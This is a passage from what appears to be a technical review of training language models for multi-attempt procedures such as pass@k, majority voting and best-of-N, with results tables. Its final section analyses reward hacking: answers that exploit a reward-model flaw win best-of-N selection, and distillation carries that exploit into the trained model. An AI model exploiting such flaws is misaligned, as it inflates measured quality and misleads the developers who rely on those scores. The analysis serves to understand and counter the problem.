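| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 | 6.0 / 10.2 |

Training for eight attempts gave better pass@16 than training for 16. The noise in the 16-attempt estimate evidently did more harm than the mismatch between training for eight attempts and testing with 16. The standard errors, from three runs, are about one point or less on MATH and HumanEval and between two and five points on ARC-AGI-1. Adding a bonus for varied output to ordinary training gave Gemma a pass@16 of only 44.0% on MATH, even after Walder and Karkhanis tuned the size of the bonus.

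On MATH and HumanEval, training for eight attempts lowered single-answer accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points, because it puts less weight on problems the model already solves often. On ARC-AGI-1, it raised single-answer accuracy sharply. Ordinary training stalled on ARC-AGI-1 and found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles over the whole run, while training for eight attempts found one for 84%. Training for eight attempts gives a rare success on a hard puzzle up to eight times its usual weight, which may have been enough to get learning started.

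### Graded rewards

A program that passes nine of ten tests is more useful as a training example than one that doesn't run, but pass@k treats them alike. The generalisation to graded rewards is max@k, the average of the highest reward among $k$ attempts:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)\big].$$

The same estimator applies. In each group, an answer's margin is the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the other $k-1$ answers, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The answer's credit is its average margin over groups.

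*The Best of N Worlds* shows how much graded rewards can matter for a small model. Its experiments applied ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CodeContests. Rewarding only programs that passed every test reduced pass@1 from 21.1% to 9.2% and pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised pass@1 to 25.7%, though pass@128 still fell slightly, to 51.6%. All-or-nothing rewards worked for Tang and colleagues' 70B model, which produced complete solutions more often, so the 7B model probably did worse because it earned rewards too rarely.

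The paper's main contribution addresses a different mismatch, between the policy being trained and the one that produced the answers. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates to reduce sampling, so after the first update the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. The standard correction multiplies an answer's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With max@k, each group needs the product of its $k$ ratios, which is impractical to calculate for every group. But the ratios are usually close to 1, so the product is close to 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If eight answers have each become 2% more likely, the product is 1.172 and the approximation is 1.16. The approximation lets the program count groups again instead of listing them.

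The table shows max@128, the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs. Training used only CodeContests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Walder and Karkhanis's credit | The same objective, with GRPO's usual centring and scaling | Corrected for old samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.0 | 64.7 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.8 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 61.6 |
| LiveBench | 24.1 | 22.7 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
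| CodeForces | 22.6 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| MBPP | 61.9 | 48.4 | 67.3 | 71.0 |

The corrected method was significantly better than the runner-up on every benchmark except LiveBench, by up to 3.7 points. On CodeContests, it improved on the starting model by less than one point, while the other methods scored below the starting model. Because max@128 gives partial credit, some of these gains may come from programs that pass more tests but still fail at least one.

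### Credit that sums to zero

In the table, the model trained with Walder and Karkhanis's credit did worse than the starting model on all five benchmarks, while training on the same objective with GRPO's centring and scaling gave better results than their version on all five. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. The credit is the amount by which one answer beats others, so it is never negative. Each update therefore makes some sampled answers more likely and leaves the excess to average out by chance, which adds noise.

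The usual remedy is to subtract the average credit of the other answers. Here that would bias the gradient, because answer $i$ is one of the competitors that determine the other answers' credit. Takashiro and colleagues therefore leave out two answers at a time: when calculating the baseline for answer $i$, they work out each other answer's credit as if $i$ had never been drawn. The result simplifies to

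$$A_i = u_i - v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is the average best score in groups of $k$ that include answer $i$, and $v_i$ is the average best score in groups of $k$ that exclude it. These credits sum to zero in every batch. For four programs and $k=2$:

| Share of tests passed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walder and Karkhanis's credit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Centred credit | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.33 |

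The program that passes 60% of the tests now gets slightly negative credit, because pairs that include it do a little worse on average than pairs that don't.

Takashiro and colleagues show that several methods, including the centred version in *The Best of N Worlds*, assign the same credit up to a scaling factor. A little algebra shows that Tang and colleagues' "biased" credit is also this one for $k = n-1$, which is consistent with its good results with PPO.

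They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with $k=2$. On the Llama model, they calculated a proxy for gradient variance from the optimizer's running averages, and it was 77.4% lower than with Walder and Karkhanis's credit. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, pass@256 was 5.2% higher for Qwen and 2.4% higher for Llama. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive at very small numbers of attempts. The method needs at least one more sample than the number of attempts it trains for.

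### Majority voting

Majority voting requires an answer key during training, but no way to check answers when the model is in use. It is also harder to satisfy than pass@k, because one correct attempt in 16 is enough for pass@16 but loses the vote if another answer appears twice.

Suppose the correct answer needs at least $m$ of $k$ votes to win. The probability of winning is a sum of binomial terms, and its derivative simplifies to

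$$k\binom{k-1}{m-1}\,p^{\,m-1}(1-p)^{k-m}.$$

Apart from the factor $k$, this is the chance that the other $k-1$ votes include exactly $m-1$ correct ones, so that the last vote decides the outcome. With 15 votes and only one wrong alternative, the correct answer needs eight:

| Probability of the correct answer | Weight for pass@15 | Weight for a majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.002 |
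| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | under 0.000001 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | practically 0 | 0.002 |

A small improvement in $p$, the probability that a single attempt is correct, is most likely to change the winner of a majority vote when $p$ is near 0.5. At 0.1 or 0.9 the result is already almost certain, so a small improvement makes little difference. If the wrong votes are spread over many answers, the correct answer can win with fewer votes, and a small improvement matters most at a lower $p$. When five votes out of 15 are enough, its effect is greatest at $p = 4/14$, or about 29%.

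Tang and colleagues' leave-one-out credit shows the same pattern in individual batches. Leaving aside exact ties, removing one vote can change the result only if the leading answer is one vote ahead. If the correct answer leads by four votes to three, each of the four correct attempts gets positive credit on average. If a wrong answer leads by four to three, each vote for it gets negative credit. At six to two, removing any one vote leaves the result unchanged, so the model learns nothing from the batch. In their MATH experiments with four votes, an 8B model trained this way had somewhat higher majority-vote and single-answer accuracy on the training problems than one trained normally.

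### Compute Aligned Training

Ousherovitch and Tewari bring these cases into one framework, which they call Compute Aligned Training. They treat each procedure as an operator $T$ on the policy. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that the procedure returns the correct answer. The weight on the ordinary gradient is then

$$\frac{d\tilde p}{dp}\;\;\text{for reinforcement learning}, \qquad \frac{p}{\tilde p}\,\frac{d\tilde p}{dp}\;\;\text{for fine-tuning on correct answers}.$$

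The extra factor appears because fine-tuning maximises the logarithm of the probability, and it makes a large difference for pass@k. In reinforcement learning, the weight approaches $k$ on the hardest problems, but in fine-tuning it never exceeds 1, so the method only reduces the weight on problems that are already easy enough. With $k=64$, the fine-tuning weight is 0.72 when $p = 0.01$ and 0.008 when $p = 0.1$. An earlier method, Direct Coverage Optimization, used the same fine-tuning formula for pass@k, and Ousherovitch and Tewari extend the idea to other procedures and to reinforcement learning.

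With a formula for the weight, a batch doesn't need to contain $k$ answers. Tang and colleagues' method needs a group in which exactly one answer is correct, while Compute Aligned Training multiplies by the probability of that event. If $p$ is known, the second approach gives the same average gradient with less noise. Developers could then train for 64 attempts with four samples per problem. But they would have to estimate $p$ from those four samples, and Walder and Karkhanis's impossibility result means some bias is unavoidable.

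Because $\tilde p$ can depend on the probability of every wrong answer as well as on $p$, calculating all the effects would require sampling many alternatives. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead use what they call the diagonal approximation, which keeps only the direct effect of the correct answer's own probability. This is exact for pass@k, where it doesn't matter which wrong answers the model gives, but the result of majority voting depends heavily on whether the wrong votes go to one rival or to fifty. In fine-tuning, they replace the comparison with rival answers with a fixed threshold, such as 40% of the votes. In reinforcement learning, they set the threshold just above the number of votes they expect for the most common wrong answer in the batch.

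On 81 MATH problems with eight votes, the approximation made the gradient 23.6% too large on average. This figure assumes that when the correct answer gains probability, each wrong answer loses probability in proportion to how much it has. Under that assumption, the gradient's direction is still right, so the error acts like a somewhat larger training step. The measurement doesn't include the additional error from fixing the threshold.

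A small trial tested one way to account for competing answers, an added term that lowers the probability of likely wrong tokens. With 64 votes, accuracy was 16.2% after standard fine-tuning, 17.6% with the majority-vote weight and 18.2% with the new term.

### Results on maths problems

The clearest results come from fine-tuning Mistral 7B for pass@k on MATH. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained on final answers without worked solutions, so $p$ was the probability of the correct answer. Each model had two epochs of standard fine-tuning, then three with the weights for its target.

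| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (standard) | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| 4 attempts | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| 16 attempts | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| 64 attempts | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

Each model is the best of the four at the number of attempts it was trained for. The standard errors are about two points, so the gain of 7.8 points at 64 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of 2.3 points at one attempt could be. The orderly pattern across the table makes both the gain and the loss more believable.

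The evidence for majority voting is weaker. Here the models learned from full worked solutions to the easier MATH problems. Compared with standard fine-tuning, fine-tuning for eight, 16 and 64 votes raised accuracy with that many votes by 1.5, 2.3 and 1.0 points, but each score has a standard error of 1.9 to 2.0 points. The models answered the same test problems, so the error on the difference is probably smaller, but the paper doesn't report it. The reported 64-vote result uses a threshold of 40%, and a threshold of 25% gave no improvement over standard fine-tuning.

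This experiment also has a problem with $p$. The weight should depend on how often the model reaches the correct answer by any route, but $p$ is calculated as the probability of the one reference solution. Any particular solution of a hundred tokens or more is extremely improbable, even on an easy problem. Most examples would therefore look equally hard and get nearly the same weight, whatever their actual difficulty.

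The same issue affects the reinforcement learning results for pass@k. Training for 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%, again with standard errors of about two points. But as the paper describes it, the weight depends on the probability of the exact text the model sampled instead of the model's success rate on the problem. For solutions of a few hundred tokens, this would make the weights almost equal, so it is unclear whether the intended reweighting produced the gain.

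For majority voting with reinforcement learning, the batch supplies a success rate. Training for four votes raised accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to 23.0%. When models were tested with the number of votes they were trained for, accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, from 14.4% to 15.0% with four votes and from 17.6% to 18.1% with eight.

### Best-of-N in a protein model

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested graded rewards outside language by training ProtGPT2, a model that writes protein sequences as text. For best-of-$k$, the weight on a sample is $k\,P_<^{\,k-1}$, where $P_<$ is the fraction of the model's samples that score lower. With $k=8$, a sample at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8 and a median sample gets 0.06.

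The reward depended only on the share of amino acids that repel water. It had a broad peak of about 4 near a share of 35%, a penalty between 45% and 60%, and a narrow peak of about 12 near 75%. The researchers chose this shape to resemble the difference between proteins that dissolve in water and those that sit in cell membranes. The task tests optimization and does not measure whether the sequences would fold.

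Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the lower peak because the gradual path to the higher one passes through the penalty. Its samples had an average reward of 3.2, and the best of eight averaged 6.5. After training for best-of-8, the averages were 9.8 and 12.1. Even single samples improved because the rank-based weighting gives little weight to penalised samples and much more to the rare ones that land near the higher peak.

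In another task, the model had to write a sequence whose share of water-repelling amino acids complemented that of an input sequence, so if the input had 80%, the output needed 20%. Training for best-of-8 raised the average best reward among eight samples from 8.3 to 9.4 out of 10, but lowered the average reward for a single sample from 7.3 to 5.7.

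## Single-answer accuracy and transfer to other procedures

A model trained to be used with eight attempts will sometimes have to give a single answer, because the request has to be fast or cheap or because no test can check the answer. Dai and Du describe the policy in inference-aware training as a source of candidates for best-of-N rather than a sampler that should do well on its own. Its single answers can therefore get worse, as they did in the Compute Aligned Training runs on MATH.

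### Prompt interference

On any single prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by the weight $w_k = k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so the two point the same way. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) examine how the two gradients can still conflict when averaged over prompts.

Their answer is that all prompts share the same model weights, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. They measure this *prompt interference* by the inner product of two prompts' gradients, $\nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla p(x')$. If this product is negative, a small gradient step that raises the success rate on $x$ lowers it on $x'$.

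In their smallest example, a model with two adjustable parameters chooses between the answers 0 and 1. On an easy prompt the right answer is 0, and the model gives it 86% of the time. On a hard prompt the right answer is 1, and the model gives it 10% of the time. The model represents the two prompts almost identically, so whatever makes it answer 1 more often on one does nearly the same on the other. Training for ten attempts gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.9 and the easy one a weight of 0.0000002. One large training step has these effects:

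| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 86% → 72% | over 99.9% both times |
| Hard prompt | 10% → 21% | 65% → 91% |
| Average | 48% → 46% | 83% → 95% |

With ten attempts, the loss on the easy prompt is invisible. With one, it outweighs the gain on the hard prompt.

For the general case, Barakat and colleagues define a prompt's agreement score $a(x)$ as the inner product of its gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A negative score means that improving on this prompt tends to lower average single-answer accuracy. Then

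$$\nabla\text{pass@}k\cdot\nabla\text{pass@}1 \;=\; \mathbb{E}[w_k\,a] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\big\|\nabla\text{pass@}1\big\|^2 + \mathrm{cov}(w_k, a).$$

The first term on the right can't be negative. The two gradients therefore conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, which happens when the prompts with the largest weights have gradients that oppose the average gradient. If every agreement score is positive, no choice of $k$ produces a conflict.

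In the two-prompt example, the scores are about +0.0020 for the easy prompt and −0.0013 for the hard one. With equal weights, their sum is positive. At $k=2$ the hard prompt has more than six times the weight of the easy one, which makes the weighted sum negative, and the ratio grows by the same factor each time $k$ rises by one. Barakat and colleagues prove that if all the strongly interfering prompts are harder than all the others, every $k$ above some threshold produces a conflict.

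That condition won't always hold. In a test for interference between HumanEval programming problems, the five pairs that interfered most consisted entirely of problems the model solved between 69% and 100% of the time. Training for many attempts gives such problems almost no weight, so the number of interfering pairs doesn't predict whether pass@1 will fall. It is more useful to check whether the *hard* prompts have negative agreement scores.

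### A drop of 2.4 points over five runs

Barakat and colleagues first looked for the conflict in the gradients of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only MATH problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. On the 8B model, the average agreement score was positive with equal weights and negative with the pass@k weights. This is a stress test, since leaving out medium-difficulty problems exaggerates the contrast. Each hard problem also had only one to three correct answers among 32 samples.

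Their training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 five times, each time on 2,000 randomly chosen MATH problems, and tested it on 500 others. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
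| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. The gradients for pass@8 and pass@1 were in conflict by the first checkpoint. Most of the gain in pass@8 came in the first half of training and most of the loss in pass@1 came in the second, so stopping early would have given a better trade-off between the two.

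The paper doesn't report a parallel run of ordinary training from the same model, so some of the drop in single-answer accuracy could come from further training of any kind. The result also comes from only one small model, one benchmark and one value of $k$. Still, the negative cosine is what the theory predicts, and it appeared before most of the drop.

### When the model never succeeds

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. Although pass@k training favours hard problems, raising $k$ reduced both the number of these problems the model solved within eight attempts and its average reward.

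They give two reasons. The first is that if the model never writes a correct answer, training has nothing to reinforce, whatever the weight. The second is that their estimator also gives wrong answers some reward when another answer in the batch is correct. With eight samples, one of them correct, and $k=4$, each wrong answer gets 43% of the correct one's reward, so a rare success stands out less. I find the first reason more convincing, because sharing the reward doesn't change the average gradient. On a nearly unsolved problem, that average is almost $k$ times the ordinary gradient. If the sharing did harm, it probably did so by adding noise.

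Qu and colleagues also found interference in ordinary training. Adding easy problems to the training set slowed progress on the hard ones, because the model kept improving where it already earned rewards. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), puts the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt, just long enough for the model to succeed occasionally, and trains on the hard problems both with and without this help. On the hard training problems without help, the untrained model scored 0.6 on pass@1 and 7.4 on pass@16.

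| Training problems | Ordinary training | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 |

POPE raised both measures in every row, so results over many attempts can improve without lowering single-answer accuracy. Its gain came from finding correct answers to learn from, which reweighting can't do.

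### When single answers improved too

However, training with multi-attempt objectives improved single-answer performance in some experiments. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a pass@k reward made models explore more varied answers, which then improved their ability to exploit what they had learned. Walder and Karkhanis's pass@8 training sharply raised single-answer accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Chow and colleagues' BoN-RL-V improved answers at $N=1$.

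The models' starting points explain much of the difference. Ordinary training had stalled on ARC-AGI-1, whereas the model in Barakat and colleagues' runs already solved 70% of its test problems with one attempt. A problem with that success rate has a weight of about 0.002 for pass@8, so training does almost nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve it. BoN-RL-V had a different objective, and learning to avoid answers that fool a verifier also improves single-answer accuracy.

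The studies also measure "loss" against different baselines. Barakat and colleagues compare the trained model with the model before training, while Walder and Karkhanis compare it with one that had ordinary training. A model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than the ordinarily trained one.

### Using k to control sharpening

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show why it might trail even without interference. *Sharpening* is their term for concentrating probability on solutions that the model already finds easily. They solve the pass@k objective with the usual KL penalty and find that the optimal policy is the one ordinary training would produce if each prompt had its own penalty strength:

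$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,\big(1-p^*(x)\big)^{k-1}} .$$

Here $p^*$ is the success rate of the optimal policy itself. The definition is circular, but it reduces to one equation with a single solution, which depends only on $k$, $\beta$ and the reference policy's success rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $k=4$, two prompts come out as follows:

| Reference success rate | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for four attempts | Effective penalty for four |
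|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 83% | 5.1 |

With a 60% success rate per attempt, at least one of four attempts succeeds 97% of the time, so further drift from the reference policy no longer improves the objective. Single-answer accuracy therefore ends up far below the ordinary optimum of 99.9%, although real training rarely gets near that figure on a hard problem. But the inference-aware optimum is never less accurate than the reference policy on any prompt. A drop below the starting model, like the one Barakat and colleagues measured, must therefore have another cause, such as interference through shared weights.

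The formula leads to a method called KAPPO. Before training, developers sample answers from the reference policy, estimate its success rate on each prompt, and solve for the effective penalty. They then run an existing algorithm with that penalty, or rescale the reward by the equivalent amount. Training no longer needs groups of $k$ answers, and one version uses a single new answer per prompt at each update.

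Matrenok, Menet and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH, starting from versions without earlier reinforcement learning, and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a much harder mathematics contest. Training with $k=1$ usually improved single-answer accuracy the most, but its advantage shrank as the number of test attempts grew, and training with $k=2$ or 4 usually overtook it. Code generation with partial credit showed the same pattern.

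On difficult MATH problems, the single-answer version matched Walder and Karkhanis's method. However, their method used only $k$ samples per prompt in this comparison, the minimum it can use, which makes its estimates noisiest. KAPPO has the same optimal policy as other pass@k training, so it makes the trade-off easier to adjust but doesn't remove it.

### A separate policy for each attempt

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) train five policies together and draw one answer from each, rather than drawing every answer from one policy. Even a single policy that gives five methods equal probability will use all five in five draws only 3.8% of the time. The five policies share a frozen language model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

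If one adapter always solves a problem and the other four never do, drawing once from each adapter always succeeds, while picking an adapter at random for each of five draws succeeds 67% of the time. Separate adapters can also avoid interference. In the two-prompt example, one adapter could always answer 0 and another always 1, which would solve both prompts within two attempts, though each adapter would be right only half the time.

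During training, one correct answer in each group received credit equal to the share of the group's answers that were wrong. If several answers were correct, one was chosen at random. The single-policy baseline used the same credit rule and five answers per prompt. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@5. For the five policies, pass@1 is averaged over the adapters.

| Task | One policy | Five policies |
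|---|---|---|
| Building arithmetic expressions | 93.4 / 95.5 | 32.5 / 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 56.8 / 90.6 | 39.8 / 93.2 |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 40.9 / 74.2 | 34.6 / 80.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic (school maths) | 52.1 / 85.5 | 56.6 / 90.4 |

Pass@5 rose on all four tasks, but single-answer accuracy (pass@1) fell on three. The exception, GSM-Symbolic, is weak evidence that both can rise together, because the single policy became unstable in two of three runs on that task and its pass@1 has a standard error of four points.

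Extra parameters don't explain the gains. A single adapter five times as large still scored 74.2% on Sudoku, and five independently trained adapters with the same total training computation also did worse than the jointly trained ones. The gains do depend on the credit rule, as the advantage on Sudoku shrank from 6.1 points to 2.5 with the leave-one-out credit from Tang and colleagues.

These policies depend heavily on the procedure that trained them. On Sudoku, five answers from the best single adapter solved only 46% to 48% of the puzzles, far below the ordinary single policy. Majority voting would also work poorly with these policies. When each adapter gave its most likely answer, exactly one of the five was correct on 44% of the examples, and a single correct vote out of five can at best tie. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) similarly concludes that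 more varied samples from ordinary models can improve best-of-N but don't improve majority voting.

### One model for several procedures

Developers who expect to use several procedures can put all of them into the objective. Takakura and colleagues call this inference-aware meta-alignment. For each procedure $T_i$ and its reward $r_i$, they calculate the average reward $R_i$ of the answer that the procedure returns, then maximise

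$$g(R_1,\dots,R_m) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $g$ can be a weighted average or the worst of the $m$ results.

This matters most when the rewards conflict. Suppose an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, one user's reward is $1-y^2$ and another's is $1-(1-y)^2$. The first user wants 0 and the second wants 1. Ordinary training on the average reward, with no KL penalty, always gives 0.5. If each user will instead receive the best of several answers by their own reward, the optimal policy spreads out, and for $N=2$ it is uniform. The formula in the paper gives these average rewards, which are the same for both users:

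| Policy trained for | Single answer | Best-of-N at the same N |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

Takakura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with one reward for answers near length 50 and another for answers near length 150. Standard training produced medium-length answers that suited neither target. Training for best-of-$N$ produced both short and long answers, and a larger $N$ pushed the lengths further apart.

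They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for best-of-4 on helpfulness and best-of-4 on harmlessness, with larger reward models as judges. The model achieved better combinations of the two qualities than standard training did when it answered with selection, but it had no advantage without selection. One model can therefore serve two kinds of selection. The framework would also allow single-answer generation to be included as one of the procedures, which might protect single-answer quality, but they trained only for best-of-4 in the helpfulness experiment.

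A change in $N$ alone is a milder kind of transfer, and Balashankar and colleagues' exponential rewards coped with it well.

### Whether distilled models still gain from selection

A distilled model answers well in a single attempt, but a developer may later want to sample several answers from it and select the best. In theory, this second round of best-of-N should add to the gains from the first, but real distillation can make the answers less varied, which limits how much selection helps.

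The most direct measurement is the distillation comparison by Chow and colleagues. Even the model trained only on the verifier's top choices gained in best-of-N accuracy, so training on selected answers did not eliminate the benefit of selection. Such fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, which may have helped to preserve variety.

On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own answers, has a worse record. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that it raised students' pass@1 but left their pass@16 below the teacher's. A 4-billion-parameter student had a pass@16 of 78.7% on the 2024 AIME, against the teacher's 80.0%, and 65.7% on the 2025 contest, against 73.3%. Each contest has 30 problems, so the first gap is less than half a problem and the second about two. The paper's remedy monitors how spread out the student's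 predictions are, and it raised pass@16 by 4.6 and 4.3 points respectively.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a similar problem when the teacher is the same model as the student but has a correct solution in its prompt. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of reinforcement learning, but the pass@k curves flattened, so further samples stopped helping. The models also failed on unfamiliar tasks that required varied strategies.

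They trace this to the sampled solutions. Ideal reinforcement learning preserves the relative probabilities of equally correct answers, while self-distillation can widen the gaps between them. Suppose a model uses method A in 75% of its correct solutions and method B in the rest, and the teacher gives a probability of 99% to whichever method it has just been shown. Minimising the reverse KL divergence averages the teacher's log-probabilities over the demonstrations, so the student learns to use A about 91% of the time. If the next round draws its demonstrations from that student, B becomes rarer still.

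None of these experiments answers the question for BOND, vBoN or WIND. Balashankar and colleagues applied best-of-4 to BOND and BoNBoN models, but they measured win rates against the reference policy's own best-of-4, which don't directly show how much selection improved each model. Plotting reward against the number of answers drawn from one of the models that Sessa and colleagues trained would show this.

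## Reward hacking under selection, distillation and inference-aware training

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model, perhaps by opening with a phrase it overrates, and that these answers score higher than all others despite being the worst. Best-of-$N$ returns one of them whenever the $N$ draws include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

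| $N$ | Chance of returning an exploit | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 80% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 98.5% | 52% |
| 256 | 92% | 99.6% | 8% |

The true win rate peaks at about 82% near $N = 10$ and then falls sharply, while the measured win rate keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in 2023 and called it overoptimization. It explains why Chow and colleagues found the highest accuracy at a moderate $N$.

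Distillation doesn't remove the flaw. If a model copied the procedure perfectly, eight rounds of best-of-2 distillation would be equivalent to best-of-256, and the model would write an exploit 92% of the time even when sampling a single answer.

### How coverage and reward error limit best-of-N

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by its average squared difference from true quality over the reference policy's answers:

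$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r(y)-R(y))^2\big].$$

They compare the selected answers with those of some better policy $\pi^*$, and ask how far the average true quality falls short. This depends on how well the reference policy covers $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's answers, $C = 10$. A larger $C$ means worse coverage.

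For any method that can only sample and score answers, some problem exists on which the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-N, if true quality lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls with $N$ because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to $N$, so the average squared error among selected answers can be up to $N$ times as large as among ordinary draws.

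With $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are both 0.1 at $N = 100$. At $N = 1{,}000$ they are 0.01 and 0.32. The total is smallest around $N = 160$, where it is 0.19, while the limit for any method is of order 0.03.

Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best possible $N$, the shortfall of best-of-N can scale as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the general limit scales as $\varepsilon$. Making the reward model eight times more accurate would then reduce the shortfall of best-of-N only fourfold. This happens because $N$ controls both how thoroughly the procedure searches and how far it drifts from the reference policy, and the best setting for one may be wrong for the other.

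If, however, no answer is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference policy, a well-chosen $N$ reduces the shortfall to order $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. On problems with right and wrong answers, where $\pi^*$ is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, that ratio is the same for every correct answer and $C_\infty = C$. Best-of-N is then nearly optimal, provided that the developer chooses $N$ well.

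### Pessimistic selection

To separate the two jobs, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2]$. This penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The optimal policy under the new penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

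where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below $\lambda$ disappear, and above it an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. The researchers call the method inference-time pessimism, because it assumes that very high scores may be mistakes.

To sample from this distribution, a program:

1. draws $N$ answers, scores them, and finds the $\lambda$ that makes the weights average to one
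2. goes through a set of $N$ draws and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight
3. returns the first accepted answer, or one further draw from the reference policy if it accepts none.

Suppose that, in the opening example, ordinary answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and exploits score 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, $\lambda$ is about 0.24 and exploits make up 3.8% of the returned answers. Best-of-4 has almost the same rate, so pessimism does not specifically detect exploits. Its advantage is that the rate stays near 3.8% whether the developer draws 256 answers or a million.

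The formal guarantee is similar. For any fixed $\beta$, the bound on the shortfall holds at every sufficiently large $N$. With $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the bound matches the general limit up to a constant. But developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C$, so they have to tune $\beta$.

No choice of $\beta$ gives the exponential weights of the KL-penalised policy this guarantee. The number of draws needed to sample from that policy in this way can also grow as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The pessimistic rule needs closer to $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$ draws, times a logarithmic factor.

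Huang and colleagues tested both rules with up to 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

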